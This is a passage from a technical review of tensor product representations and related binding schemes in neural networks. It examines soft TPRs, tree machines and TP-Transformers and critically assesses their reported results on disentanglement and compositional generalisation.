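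They tested this on 35,379 parse trees of English sentences. With 200 role dimensions and 150 filler dimensions (30,000 numbers in all), the error stayed below 1% for trees of fewer than 150 nodes. Exact unbinding would need about 8.6 × 10⁵⁷ numbers, because the widest node in the data has 98 children and the deepest of these trees has 29 levels. The method saves space by reserving none for empty positions. It doesn't compress the contents of a tree, since storing 150 filler vectors of 150 entries separately would take only 22,500 numbers.

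Decoding trees was harder than decoding flat sequences, where two bindings per role dimension were possible. The decoder has to find out which positions in the tree are filled, so Haley and Smolensky attach marks to the labels of leaves and last children. If the decoder misreads one mark, it can miss a whole branch or search for one that doesn't exist.

Hashing also removes two benefits of structured roles. Neighbouring positions get unrelated vectors, so nothing a network learns about one position carries over to the next. The vectors for a position and its parent have no fixed relation, so no single matrix can move every node of a subtree up one level. The system has to extract a phrase by decoding each node and encoding it again. Plate's code, which represents a path as a product of role vectors, still allows extraction in one noisy step.

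### Storing deep structures at a fixed size

Pence, Yamada and Singh (2026), in *Recursive Binding on a Budget*, combine hashed roles with a small tensor product in a method they call orthogonal subspace carving. A word has two or three short vectors instead of one long vector. The steps are:

1. Join the names of all the roles on the word's path into one string, and hash it to generate a random subspace.
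2. Remove from each of the word's vectors the part that lies in that subspace, and rescale what remains to length 1.
3. Take the tensor product of the results and add it to the memory.

With *p* vectors of *d* entries per word, the memory has *d*ᵖ entries, however deep the structure. To find which word fills a role, the system binds every word in the vocabulary to that role and picks the word whose binding best matches the memory. The noise in a match score is √((*N* − 1)/*d*ᵖ) for *N* bindings, which is nearly Plate's rate with *d*ᵖ in place of the number of dimensions.

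With two 200-entry vectors per word, the method retrieved 99.77% of 1,000 bindings correctly. The best of 14 vector symbolic codes retrieved 13.18% with 4,096 dimensions and 35.88% with 8,100. Accuracy was the same with 48 nested roles per word as with one. With three 80-entry vectors, the method retrieved 99.85% of 10,000 bindings.

The comparison at 1,000 bindings uses memories of very different sizes, because two 200-entry vectors make a 40,000-entry memory. Pence and colleagues acknowledge that the older codes do slightly better when the memories are the same size. Subspace carving's advantage is in total storage. In a holographic code, a word vector is as long as the memory, so a 40,000-entry memory with 1,000 words takes about 40 million numbers. Subspace carving takes 440,000 because each word needs only 400. This saving applies to learned word vectors. A system with random word vectors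 could regenerate them from a hash, as subspace carving already does for roles, instead of storing them.

In exchange, the method gives up unbinding. Removing part of a vector destroys information, so the system can check whether a given word fills a role but cannot compute the filler from the memory. Pence and colleagues reply that other codes have to search the vocabulary anyway to clean up their results. This is fair for retrieving single words, but it doesn't apply to the linear operations of a strict TPR, which can exchange two fillers or extract a phrase without identifying any word in it.

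Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026) take the opposite view in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, writing that "a representation that cannot be exactly taken apart was never composed". They argue that a system with a lossy code can add a fact to a memory but can never cleanly remove one. However, a system that has correctly identified a filler can recompute its binding exactly and subtract it. Plate suggested doing this to make the later items in a sequence easier to retrieve.

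Chuma and colleagues' code works on strings of bits. It binds a role R to a filler F as R ⊕ shift(F), where ⊕ is XOR and the shift is a reversible scrambling based on Galois-field arithmetic, a kind of algebra on bits. XORing the result with R cancels the role, and reversing the shift then returns F exactly. They estimate that 1,000 bits can hold structures about seven levels deep.

The exactness holds for a single pair. For a whole structure, their formula combines the bindings with XOR as well:

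R₁ ⊕ shift(F₁) ⊕ R₂ ⊕ shift(F₂)

XOR gives the same result in any order, so exchanging F₁ and F₂ does not change the code. "The dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog" get the same code, although Chuma and colleagues state that the codes differ. Adding up word vectors has the same defect. Kanerva's codes also bind with XOR but avoid the problem because they combine the bindings by majority vote.

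## Soft tensor products and graded symbols

A holographic code is noisy to read, but the stored vector is still an exact function of the structure's bindings. In a Soft TPR, the stored vector itself can miss every exact TPR by a small amount. Sun and colleagues define a grid z as a Soft TPR if

||z − ψ|| < ε

for some exact TPR ψ. The double bars stand for the length of a grid (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and ε is a small positive number that the definition leaves open.

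### How much displacement unbinding can absorb

Unbinding a Soft TPR returns each filler with some error, and a short calculation gives its size. Write z = ψ + δ, where δ is the displacement. Then

z uᵢ = ψ uᵢ + δ uᵢ = fᵢ + δ uᵢ

Each entry of δ uᵢ is the dot product of one row of δ with uᵢ, so it is at most the length of that row times the length of uᵢ. Over all the rows together,

||δ uᵢ|| ≤ ||δ|| ||uᵢ|| < ε ||uᵢ||

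A reader then rounds the result to the nearest filler in the vocabulary. If *g* is the smallest distance between any two fillers, rounding returns the right one as long as the error is below *g*/2. The bound guarantees this if

ε ≤ *g* / (2||uᵢ||)

Take the example with cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). The two fillers are √2 apart, and the unbinding vector for subject, (1, −1), also has length √2. Rounding therefore recovers the subject correctly for every ε below 0.5. The unbinding vector for object has length 1, so the object is safe up to 0.71. The limit for the subject is tight, as a displacement of length exactly 0.5 shows:

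```
"cats chase dogs"     displacement        soft grid
     1  0             -0.25   0.25       0.75  0.25
     1  1      +       0.25  -0.25   =   1.25  0.75
```

Unbinding the subject from the soft grid gives (0.5, 0.5), which is as close to dogs as to cats.

This is the worst case, because the displacement points straight from one filler to the other. If it points in a random direction, the typical error is ε||uᵢ||/√*m*, where *m* is the number of role dimensions. For *m* = 12, that is less than a third of the bound.

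Here, how far the roles are from being linearly dependent matters too. If the object vector were (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 1), the roles would still be independent and unbinding an exact TPR would still be perfect. But the unbinding vector for subject would be (1, −10), and the largest safe ε would fall from 0.5 to 0.07. Among roles of length 1, orthonormal roles tolerate the most error, since every unbinding vector then has length 1 too.

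Orthonormal roles also guarantee that unbinding and rounding one role at a time finds the exact TPR closest to z, which may not happen with other roles. The soft grid above is 0.5 from "cats chase dogs" and 1.12 from the next closest sentence, so a search over whole sentences would still give the right answer where unbinding produces a tie.

### A network that learns soft TPRs

Sun and colleagues built the Soft TPR Autoencoder to learn such representations from images. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then tries to reproduce the input from the code. For MPI3D, a set of images of a robot arm holding an object, theirs works as follows:

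1. The encoder, a convolutional network, turns an image into z, a list of 384 numbers that the next step treats as a grid of 32 rows and 12 columns.
2. The unbinding step multiplies z by ten role vectors and gets ten "soft fillers" of 32 entries each. The role vectors are random and orthonormal, and they stay fixed throughout training, so each one is its own unbinding vector.
3. The quantisation step replaces each soft filler with the nearest vector from a learned list of 50 fillers.
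4. The network binds these fillers to their roles and adds the results, which gives an exact TPR, ψ\*.
5. The decoder draws the image from ψ\*.

The encoder's output can therefore be soft, but the decoder only ever receives the exact version.

Training minimises a weighted sum of several terms. The squared distance ||z − ψ\*||² pushes z towards an exact TPR but does not enforce any particular ε. Another term is the image reconstruction error. Two more come from the vector-quantised autoencoder, an earlier method for learning discrete codes. One moves each chosen filler in the list towards the soft filler it replaced, and the other moves the soft filler towards the chosen one.

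The distance term overlaps with the quantisation terms. Because the roles are orthonormal, it splits into

||z − ψ\*||² = Σᵢ ||f̃ᵢ − fᵢ||² + ||remainder||²

where f̃ᵢ is the soft filler for role *i* and fᵢ is its replacement. The sum measures what the quantisation terms already penalise. The remainder, which no choice of fillers can produce, accounts for 64 of the 384 dimensions, because there are ten roles and twelve role dimensions.

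None of these terms makes role 1 stand for colour and role 2 for shape. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that images alone can't determine this assignment, because infinitely many ways of mixing the underlying factors would produce the same images. Sun and colleagues therefore train on pairs of images that differ in one factor, and tell the network which factor differs but not its values. One loss term compares the two images' fillers role by role and is small when the fillers differ most in the labelled role. With three roles and the first one labelled, this term is 0.24 if the distances between the fillers are 2, 0 and 0, and 2.24 if they are 0, 2 and 0.

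The other pair term swaps the two images' fillers for the labelled role and trains the decoder to reconstruct each image from the other's altered code. Because the images differ in only one factor, a perfect swap turns each code into the other image's code, so the term doesn't teach the network new combinations. On MPI3D, the search for good settings gave this term a weight of 0.0000, so of the two pair terms, only the comparison of distances contributed.

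So the analyst supplies the role scheme through the labels, and the network learns the fillers and how to find them in an image.

### Scores on standard image sets

The evaluation uses three image sets in which each image is a combination of known factors. Cars3D varies the type of car and two viewing angles, Shapes3D varies six factors of an object in a coloured room, and MPI3D varies seven factors. The main score, DCI, measures disentanglement. A model learns to predict the factors from the code, and the score is high if each entry of the code helps predict only one factor.

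The table compares the method with the best of seven baselines on each dataset. Ada-GVAE-k is an autoencoder that also trains on image pairs, but it is given only the number of factors that changed. VCT is unsupervised.

| Image set | Soft TPR | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | 0.863 ± 0.027 | Ada-GVAE-k, 0.664 ± 0.167 |
| Shapes3D | 0.926 ± 0.028 | Ada-GVAE-k, 0.963 ± 0.077 |
| MPI3D | 0.828 ± 0.015 | VCT, 0.475 ± 0.005 |

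The advantage on MPI3D is large. On Shapes3D the baseline does better with less supervision, although the spreads overlap. The results are less favourable to Soft TPR on the mutual information gap, which measures the difference in informativeness between the two entries most informative about a factor. Ada-GVAE-k leads on Cars3D (0.395 against 0.348), another baseline, Slow-VAE, leads on Shapes3D (0.615 against 0.471), and Soft TPR leads only on MPI3D.

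To compute DCI, Sun and colleagues reduce each code to ten numbers, one per role, each recording which filler from the list the quantisation step chose. The scores therefore show that soft training produces good exact TPRs, but they don't describe z itself, because any z that rounds to the same fillers would get the same scores.

To find out which ingredients matter, Sun and colleagues removed two of them and scored the results on MPI3D:

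| Version | DCI |
|---|---|
| Neither ingredient | 0.225 ± 0.034 |
| Distributed roles, but z forced close to an exact TPR | 0.598 ± 0.093 |
| Soft z, but one slot per role | 0.704 ± 0.135 |
| Both ingredients | 0.828 ± 0.015 |

The second row shows the result with a much larger weight on the distance term. The drop of 0.23 fits the idea that isolated targets are hard to learn. But the larger weight also reduces the relative influence of the other terms, including the pair term that ties roles to factors, so the experiment can't show whether the drop comes from the rigid representation or from neglect of the label.

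The difference in the third row surprised Sun and colleagues, and it is puzzling because the slot and distributed versions can represent the same functions. With orthonormal roles, the distributed code is just a rotation of the slot code, and the encoder's last layer can perform any rotation by changing its weights. The difference may come from the training algorithm, Adam, which scales each weight's update separately and is therefore sensitive to the choice of axes. It may also be due to chance, since the slot version's scores vary so much between runs that the full model is less than one standard deviation above the slot version's average. Neither explanation would make distributed roles an inherently better code.

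The first row may be a misprint. Sun and colleagues report the same figure, 0.225 ± 0.034, for a different experiment, in which they kept both ingredients and removed the image pairs. Two experiments are unlikely to agree to three decimal places in both the average and the spread. If the figure belongs to the second experiment, the image pairs matter more than softness or distributed roles, and without them the method scores well below VCT, which doesn't use them.

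In another variant, the decoder generated the image from z instead of ψ\*, and DCI fell to 0.718. So the exact TPR in the middle of the network improves DCI, even though the encoder needn't produce one.

### Does the soft part carry structure or just information?

Softness might matter more to a network that uses the representation afterwards. Sun and colleagues trained small networks to predict the numerical factors, such as position or viewing angle, from either z or ψ\*, using only 100 or 250 labelled images. The scores are R², where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average:

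| Image set | 100 images, exact | 100 images, soft | 250 images, exact | 250 images, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | 0.361 | 0.638 | 0.537 | 0.832 |
| Shapes3D | 0.447 | 0.481 | 0.669 | 0.728 |
| MPI3D | 0.415 | 0.531 | 0.598 | 0.621 |

The soft form does better in all six comparisons. The gain is large on Cars3D, but on Shapes3D, and on MPI3D with 250 images, it is smaller than the spread between runs.

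Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to the flexible form of z, which they say can represent quasi-compositional structure, meaning structure that doesn't divide neatly into fillers and roles. But these images contain no such structure, because a program or a robot produced each one by setting every factor to a definite value, and the image sets contain every possible combination.

A simpler explanation is that the network computes ψ\* from z by rounding, so z contains everything in ψ\* plus whatever the rounding discarded. On Cars3D, for example, the list has 106 fillers for 199 types of car, so no single role can identify the car. Rounding also makes continuous quantities harder to predict. If neighbouring positions of the robot arm produce neighbouring soft fillers, a predictor trained on positions 10 and 12 can interpolate to position 11. After rounding, position 11 may have a filler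 that did not appear in the predictor's training data.

Results from the start of training support this reading. After 100 of the 200,000 training steps, DCI on Shapes3D was only 0.057, so the rounded code hardly separated the factors. Yet a predictor that used z reached an R² of 0.981, compared with 0.684 for the best baseline with a ten-number code. VCT, whose codes have 5,120 numbers, showed the same pattern, with a DCI of 0.044 and an R² of 0.886. A large continuous code can evidently carry a lot of information about an image while having hardly any compositional structure. Sun and colleagues padded the baselines' short codes to match the length of z, but padding can't restore information that those codes have already lost.

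The benefit also shrinks as the number of labelled images grows. With 100 images from MPI3D, predictors reached 0.490 with Soft TPR and at most 0.206 with the baselines. With the full training set, the reported ratios imply about 0.9 for Soft TPR and 0.98 for Slow-VAE. On visual puzzles made from Shapes3D images, Soft TPR was ahead with 500 examples (36.0% correct against 27.7%) but behind the COMET baseline with all the examples (86.9% against 98.3%).

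A Soft TPR might still be able to represent quasi-compositional structure. A direct test would use deliberately ambiguous images, such as a shape partway between a cube and a ball, and check whether z moves away from the exact TPRs in proportion to the ambiguity.

### Were any combinations held out?

On the image sets, the predictors are tested on 1,000 randomly chosen images. Every image is a unique combination of all its factors, so each test image is new in a trivial sense, but random selection doesn't remove a particular pair of values, such as red and cube, from training. High scores are therefore little evidence that the predictors can handle novel sets of seen bindings, and no evidence that they can handle novel bindings.

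The study's only systematic test is a small preliminary experiment on language. It uses sys-bAbI, a set of short stories with questions, in which one version of the test set differs systematically from the training stories. On that version, error rates rose from 2.79% to 3.64% with the soft form and from 4.54% to 6.51% with its rounded version. The error rate of the best specialised model, which also uses tensor products, rose from 0.45% to 1.21%. The soft form therefore had a lower error rate than the rounded version and a smaller increase on the systematic test, but the specialised model made only a third as many errors as the soft form on that test. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the autoencoder, which learned its representations only by reproducing the stories, while the specialised models trained directly on the questions.

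Sun and colleagues acknowledge that studies have found little evidence that disentangled codes improve compositional generalisation. They cite the suggestion that such codes are necessary but not sufficient, and that the network must also process them compositionally. Liang and colleagues' dot-drawing network is consistent with this second requirement, since it received separate coordinates but still mixed them.

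*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) tests a network layer that processes TPRs. The input TPRs are exact and built by hand from the factors of simple shapes, not learned. The layer can look up objects by a binding, for example by finding whichever object is yellow and returning the filler of its shape role. It then transforms that filler and binds it to a role in the output. The task gives the network two objects and the name of a factor, and the correct answer is the first object with that factor copied from the second.

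The researchers held out whole regions of combinations, such as all red squares, or all squares in one half of the picture. In the most informative condition, both input objects are familiar and only the answer is a held-out combination. A single layer of this kind had a lower error than a standard attention layer or a residual network. Its error was still lower when the researchers added a component to the code that mixed two factors, a case in which earlier disentangled models tend to fail.

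Red squares are a new combination of bindings already seen, so the experiment doesn't test novel bindings. It also tests exact rather than soft structure and leaves out the problem of perception. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz name a learned encoder as the next step, which Sun and colleagues' method would supply. The combined approach could be tested on existing data, since *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) already scores learned codes on compositional splits of Shapes3D and MPI3D.

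Disentanglement scores have continued to rise without tensor products. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports a DCI of 0.710 on the "toy" version of MPI3D, where the best older autoencoder reached 0.300. The 0.710 isn't comparable with Sun and colleagues' 0.828, which they measured on the "real" version.

### Symbols that are present to a degree

Smolensky has relaxed the strict scheme in a different way. In Gradient Symbolic Computation, a framework that Smolensky and colleagues developed for the study of language, a symbol can be partly present. A role *r* can hold a weighted blend of fillers,

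(a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …) ⊗ r

where each weight, or activity, can vary continuously. An exact TPR is the special case in which one activity is 1 and the others are 0.

*Discrete symbolic optimization and Boltzmann sampling by continuous neural dynamics* (2018) describes how a network can move through such blends and end at a discrete structure. Every structure has the same set of roles, and a "null" filler occupies any that would otherwise be empty. A function called Harmony scores each state by how well it satisfies a set of constraints, such as the rules of a grammar. The network's activity changes continuously to raise Harmony, while a second pressure drives every role towards a single, fully active filler. For example, a penalty of a²(1 − a)² on each activity a would exert such a pressure, because it is zero only at 0 and 1. If the constraints give a binding a large penalty, the network almost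 never settles on it.

The blends help explain a pattern in French pronunciation. The final "t" of "petit" is silent in "petit chat" (little cat) but pronounced in "petit ami" (boyfriend), where it sounds like the start of the second word. Linguists have evidence for placing it in either word. Smolensky and colleagues place it in both by binding "t" to a role halfway between the two positions, like the role of the grey patch between the cat and the blanket.

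Smolensky and the linguist Matthew Goldrick developed an analysis of this kind in 2016. They proposed that "petit" ends in a weak "t" and that "ami" begins with a weak blend of the consonants that can appear in this position, including "t" and "z". When "ami" follows "petit", the two weak "t"s combine.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the final "t" of "petit" has an activity of 0.4, that each consonant in the blend at the start of "ami" has 0.3, and that speakers pronounce a consonant only if its total activity reaches 0.6. In "petit ami" the "t" totals 0.7 and is pronounced, while the "z" stays at 0.3 and is silent. No extra consonant is pronounced in "petit chat", where the "t" has only 0.4, or in "joli ami" (handsome friend), where each consonant in the blend has only 0.3.

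The analysis contains both a blend of fillers in one role and one filler spread over two roles. Sun and colleagues cite this French example in support of Soft TPRs, but blending fillers is a different relaxation from tolerating small deviations from an exact TPR. The Soft TPR Autoencoder rounds each role separately. If a speaker's mind did that here, both the 0.4 "t" and the 0.3 blend would round to silence, and the "t" would never be audible. The account depends on adding the fractions before anything becomes discrete.

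A blend is also often too far from an exact TPR to count as a small departure. With orthonormal fillers and roles, a role that holds one filler at strength 1 − *w* and another at strength *w* is *w*√2 away from the nearest exact TPR, for *w* up to ½. An even blend is 0.71 away, where the guarantee of correct rounding ends. Any ε small enough to guarantee correct rounding therefore excludes the even blends that most interest linguists. A blend of 90% and 10% is 0.14 away, well within tolerance, but rounding deletes the 10% filler.

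Conversely, the tolerance admits many representations that aren't blends, because a small displacement can point in any direction, including directions that don't lead towards any filler in the vocabulary. The size of the displacement also doesn't determine how it is distributed across roles. A structure with ten roles that each hold a 10% blend is 0.45 away from an exact TPR, and so is one with nine pure roles and one 32% blend.

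To reach a discrete result, the autoencoder chooses the filler for each role independently. Gradient Symbolic Computation instead applies its constraints to the whole structure, so a strong symbol in one role can determine which of two weak candidates fills the next.

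## Networks with tensor product structure built in

The Soft TPR Autoencoder learns tensor products by reconstructing images. Other networks have binding and unbinding built in and train directly on a task, such as answering questions or translating sentences into logic. Trainable layers, rather than an analyst, supply the filler and role vectors, and a fixed formula binds them and sums the results. Because the formula only multiplies and adds, training can backpropagate errors in the answer through it to those layers and determine what the fillers and roles represent.

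The main designs date from 2018 to 2024 and are no longer current. These networks and the ones they were compared with are tiny by today's standards.

### A memory for facts

Schlag and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products*, built a network that reads a short story one sentence at a time and then answers a question about it. Its memory F is a cube of numbers that stores facts as triples, such as Mary, is-at, kitchen. Small trainable networks turn each sentence into two entity vectors, e₁ and e₂, and three relation vectors. If Mary was in the garden before, the network unbinds the memory with e₁ and r₁ to get the old location ŵ and then replaces it:

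F ← F − e₁ ⊗ r₁ ⊗ ŵ + e₁ ⊗ r₁ ⊗ e₂

If e₁ and r₁ have length 1, unbinding the updated memory with them returns ŵ − ŵ + e₂ = e₂. The result is exact even if the vectors for Mary and John overlap, although the update then slightly changes what the memory stores about John.

Two other operations work the same way. One stores the old location under another relation, such as was-at, and the other stores the new fact in reverse, so the network can get from the kitchen to Mary. To answer a question, the network can unbind up to three times, using each result as the entity for the next step. For "Where is the milk?", it could go from the milk to Mary, who is holding it, and then to the kitchen.

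On bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of simple question about synthetic stories, the network had an average error rate of 1.34% after training on all 20 together, compared with 6.4% for the best earlier network in the comparison. For a more systematic test, Schlag and Schmidhuber added five new names to eight of the tasks. One name appeared in the training stories for all eight tasks, and the others for six, four, two and one. Accuracy stayed high on the withheld pairs of name and task. These pairs require a novel binding when the task asks about a relation in which the name never appeared in training, for example if Mary has walked between rooms but never picked anything up.

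The trained network did not always use its parts as the design suggests. The write operation alone was enough for 12 of the 20 tasks, including some that a person would expect to need more steps. In one task, the vectors for the four people were almost orthogonal, but those for four rooms fell into two clusters.

### Roles in a transformer

Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, added roles to the transformer, the architecture on which current language models are based. A transformer keeps a vector for each position in a text. In an attention layer, each position compares itself with the others and takes in a weighted average of vectors computed from them. Several "heads" do this in parallel, and the layer adds up their results. In the TP-Transformer, each position also computes a role vector r for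 each head and multiplies the head's average v̄ by it:

output = Σₕ Wₕ(v̄ₕ ⊙ rₕ)

The symbol ⊙ denotes elementwise multiplication, which is also the binding operation in Gayler's code. Each head's vectors have 64 entries, so the full tensor product of two vectors would have 4,096 entries and require too much computation.

Schlag and colleagues motivate the change with the expressions (a/b)/(c/d) and (a/d)/(c/b). Suppose that each numerator attends to its denominator, and a later position attends to both numerators. Leaving out the weight matrices, plain attention gives a + b + c + d for both expressions. With roles, the first gives

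a + b ⊙ r_a + c + d ⊙ r_c

and the second exchanges b and d, which changes the sum. But this works only if r_a and r_c differ. If the role meant nothing more than "denominator of", it would be the same for both numerators and the ambiguity would return. The role vector must therefore also depend on which numerator is asking, which it can, since each position computes its own. A standard transformer can also separate the two expressions by using other heads or the nonlinear layers between attention layers, as Schlag and colleagues acknowledge.

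They trained the networks on 120 million mathematics problems from 56 categories, written as strings of characters. The interpolation test contains new problems of the kind seen in training, and the extrapolation test goes beyond the training range:

| Network | Weights | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 44.2 million | 79.54% | 53.28% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 million | 81.92% | 54.67% |
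| TP-Transformer B | 43.0 million | 80.52% | 52.04% |
| TP-Transformer C | 30.0 million | 79.02% | 54.71% |

The gains are modest, and part of them may come from the extra weights. Version B, slightly smaller than the standard transformer, is 1 point better on interpolation and 1.2 points worse on extrapolation. Version C is more impressive because it roughly matches the standard transformer with a third fewer weights. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) reports a much larger gap on mixed arithmetic, about 83% against 61%, but its TP-Transformer had trained for 1.7 million steps and its standard transformer for 700,000.

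The learned roles are interpretable. When Schlag and colleagues clustered one head's role vectors, digits in numerators and digits in denominators fell into different clusters. A digit in the denominator of a denominator was grouped with the numerators, which matches the rule for dividing by a fraction.

Smolensky and colleagues tested novel bindings more directly with a copying task. The networks had to reproduce sequences of five digits, but in the training set no digit appeared in the position matching its value, so 4 was never fourth. They trained 100 networks of each type. None of the LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, learned to copy every possible sequence correctly, but about a third of the standard transformers and more than two-thirds of the TP-Transformers did. Built-in roles thus made the general solution about twice as likely, though standard transformers often learned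 it without them.

### Programs that operate on trees

The Differentiable Tree Machine of Soulos and colleagues builds in more. It represents trees as exact TPRs and can change them only with the fixed matrices D₀, D₁, E₀ and E₁, which extract the left or right child of a tree or join two trees under a new top node. A transformer layer decides what to do at each step, and the result is

w₁D₀T₁ + w₂D₁T₂ + w₃(E₀T₃ + E₁T₄ + s ⊗ r_top)

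The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1, each T is a weighted average of the trees in memory, and s is a symbol for the new top node. The machine writes the result to memory and repeats. Its output is the last tree it writes.

Early in training, a step may blend the left child of one tree with the right child of another. These blends contain partly present symbols, like those in Gradient Symbolic Computation, and let training adjust the choices gradually. By the end of training, the weights settled on one operation and one tree at each step, although the training objective did not require it. Forcing discrete choices throughout training reduced accuracy to below 10%.

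The final sequence of steps can be read as a program. To turn a logical form into a passive sentence, the machine must insert "was" and "by", but it has no built-in operation for inserting words. One program inserted them by extracting the right child of a tree that had none, which gives an empty tree, and then joining empty trees under the new word.

Soulos and colleagues trained the machine on 10,000 examples per task, mostly translations between sentence trees and logical forms. They tested it on adjectives that never occurred in training and, separately, on longer strings of adjectives, which fill new positions in the tree. On three of the four tasks, the machine scored 100% on both tests in all five runs. Four other networks, two of them designed for trees, scored 0% on the new adjectives and at most 19% on the new structures. On the fourth task, where the network must return a particular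 part of a tree, the machine scored 94% and 93%, and the best of the others scored 66% and 74%.

The zero scores on new adjectives are partly due to the test. A standard network scores each possible output word with trained weights, and during training it learns to give low scores to words that are never correct. The tree matrices act only on roles, so they move an unknown filler as easily as a known one.

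When the network learned the four matrices instead of having them fixed, accuracy on new adjectives stayed at 99%, but accuracy on new structures fell from 100% to 35%. A likely reason is that the role vectors are orthogonal, so the learned matrices get no training on positions that are always empty. Both versions used the same tensor product code, so the code alone did not produce the generalisation to new structures.

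### Storing only the filled positions

The sparse successor that Soulos and colleagues described in 2024 replaces the large grid with a list of fillers, each with a number for its position. The top of the tree is 1, its children are 2 and 3, and the left and right children of position 2 are 4 and 6. To extract the left child, the machine keeps the even-numbered positions and halves the numbers, so 2, 4 and 6 become 1, 2 and 3. This is a TPR in which every role is a slot. Soulos and colleagues concede that it gives up similarity between roles, but the earlier machine already lacked this because its role vectors were orthonormal.

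The new version needs about 1 million weights instead of 72 million, mostly because of a more economical way of summarising trees for the transformer. It also accepts plain sequences, treating each word as a tree with a single node. Soulos and colleagues tested it on SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Their main results give the best of five runs, but the average is often much lower:

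| SCAN test | Standard transformer, best run | Sparse machine, best run | Sparse machine, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of command | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Word seen in one training example | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Word never seen | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Longer sequences | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Withheld sentence template | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Maximally different word combinations | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

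Part of the difference is due to runs that never learned the training set. The researchers chose the best run by its test score, so that column shows what the design can achieve rather than what a user should expect.

The sparse machine clearly fails in the last row, where every word is familiar and equally frequent in training and test, but the words occur in very different combinations. It can put a nearly unknown word in a new place, yet it does no better than the transformer on this test. The machine uses its own transformer to choose operations. That transformer has to generalise too, and the tree code doesn't help it do so.

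Success on new words also depended on how word vectors were handled during training, not just on the tensor product code. Without random noise added to the word vectors during training, a version of the machine with no parser fell from 0.87 to 0 on the word it had seen in one example. Success on words never seen required random word vectors that stayed fixed during training. Both steps discourage the network from treating particular words as special cases. These results support Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that a tensor product code permits systematic processing without guaranteeing it.

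### Learning the fillers and roles

All these designs depend on earlier layers to supply the right vectors for the multiplication. Park, Choi and Lee (2024), in *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation*, argue that such networks fail at this step. In their test, the network is given a list of symbol pairs (x, y) and then has to recall the y that went with a given x. In training, the first group of x symbols occurs only with the first group of y symbols, and the second group of x only with the second group of y. The test combines the first x group with the second y group, which creates new bindings if x is the role and y is the filler.

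Fast Weight Memory, a relative of the third-order memory that processes input word by word, did poorly, especially when few other x symbols had occurred with both y groups. Park and colleagues found that its role vectors for different x symbols overlapped, and that the vector it computed for an x when answering matched poorly with the one it had computed for the same x when storing the pair. Unbinding can't work under these conditions, even if the binding is good.

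Their remedy divides the input into several parts and makes the role and filler vectors compete for them. Each part distributes a fixed amount of attention among the vectors, so a part that goes mostly to one role contributes little to the filler, and the network can repeat the step to sharpen the division. The module raised accuracy on the recall task and also helped on sys-bAbI, where the test stories for each task use names that didn't occur in that task during training. The figures are error rates, and the last network is the specialised model that did better than the Soft TPR Autoencoder:

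| Network | Same names as in training | Exchanged names |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 3.71% | 8.72% |
| Self-attentive associative memory | 0.49% | 4.19% |
| Third-order memory | 0.79% | 8.74% |
| Third-order memory with the new module | 0.69% | 5.61% |
| Fast Weight Memory | 0.79% | 2.85% |
| Fast Weight Memory with the new module | 0.45% | 1.21% |

The 2018 result is considerably weakened because, when the names are exchanged, the third-order memory makes eleven times as many errors and does only as well as Transformer-XL, which has no built-in tensor products.

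The module still did not handle every combination of known symbols in the recall task. Park, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Discrete Dictionary-based Decomposition Layer for Structured Representation Learning*, therefore gave the network learned lists of vectors for its roles and, optionally, its fillers. The network builds each role mainly from the stored vectors closest to its input. Roles and unbinding vectors can share a list, which helps them match. The method outperformed earlier models on the hardest version of the task, in which no x symbol had occurred with both y groups. The stored role vectors resemble the finite vocabulary of a strict TPR, but only approximately, because the layer mixes several of them and adds a term computed directly from the input.

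### A transformer programmed by hand

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Smolensky and several colleagues translated symbolic programs into the weights of a transformer instead of training it. Each program is a list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". The vector at each position encodes a set of variables and their values, with the variables as roles and the values as fillers. Attention finds the positions that meet a rule's condition and copies values between them. The rule language can express any computation.

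This proves that suitable weights exist, but it's weak evidence about what training finds, as the case of the fuzzy cactus showed. Because the programmers know what every weight does, they can use the programmed mechanism as a reference to compare with whatever researchers find in trained models.

### What the structure costs

The main objection to these designs is that their structure has to suit the task. The original tree machine requires trees as input and output, a shared vocabulary and a maximum depth set in advance. *Terminating Differentiable Tree Experts* (2024) notes that this machine also runs for a preset number of steps, between 12 and 28, with a separate transformer layer for each. The sparse version accepts sequences, but its score of 0.75 on longer SCAN commands depends on a parser that turns the output into trees. Without the parser, the best run scored 0.06.

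Its least artificial test is GeoQuery, in which networks turn English questions about geography into database queries. On familiar kinds of question, the best sparse machine got 73% right and the best standard transformer 88%. On questions that followed templates withheld from training, the sparse machine got 20% and the transformer 79%.

Soulos and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to hybrid systems, in which a symbolic program does the computing and a neural network only sets its parameters. Their machine multiplies and adds vectors throughout, so training can adjust it to tasks that no clean grammar describes. Results from one such hybrid, NQG, partly support them. NQG, which learns a grammar from examples, scored only 45% on familiar examples of the task that translates between active sentences and logical form, while every other network scored perfectly. But NQG was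 the only system to succeed on SCAN's maximally different combinations, with a perfect score. Soulos and colleagues decline to draw firm conclusions from GeoQuery because it has only about 500 training examples. That is reasonable for the small differences, but the transformer learned from the same examples, and a gap of 59 points on the template test is hard to dismiss.

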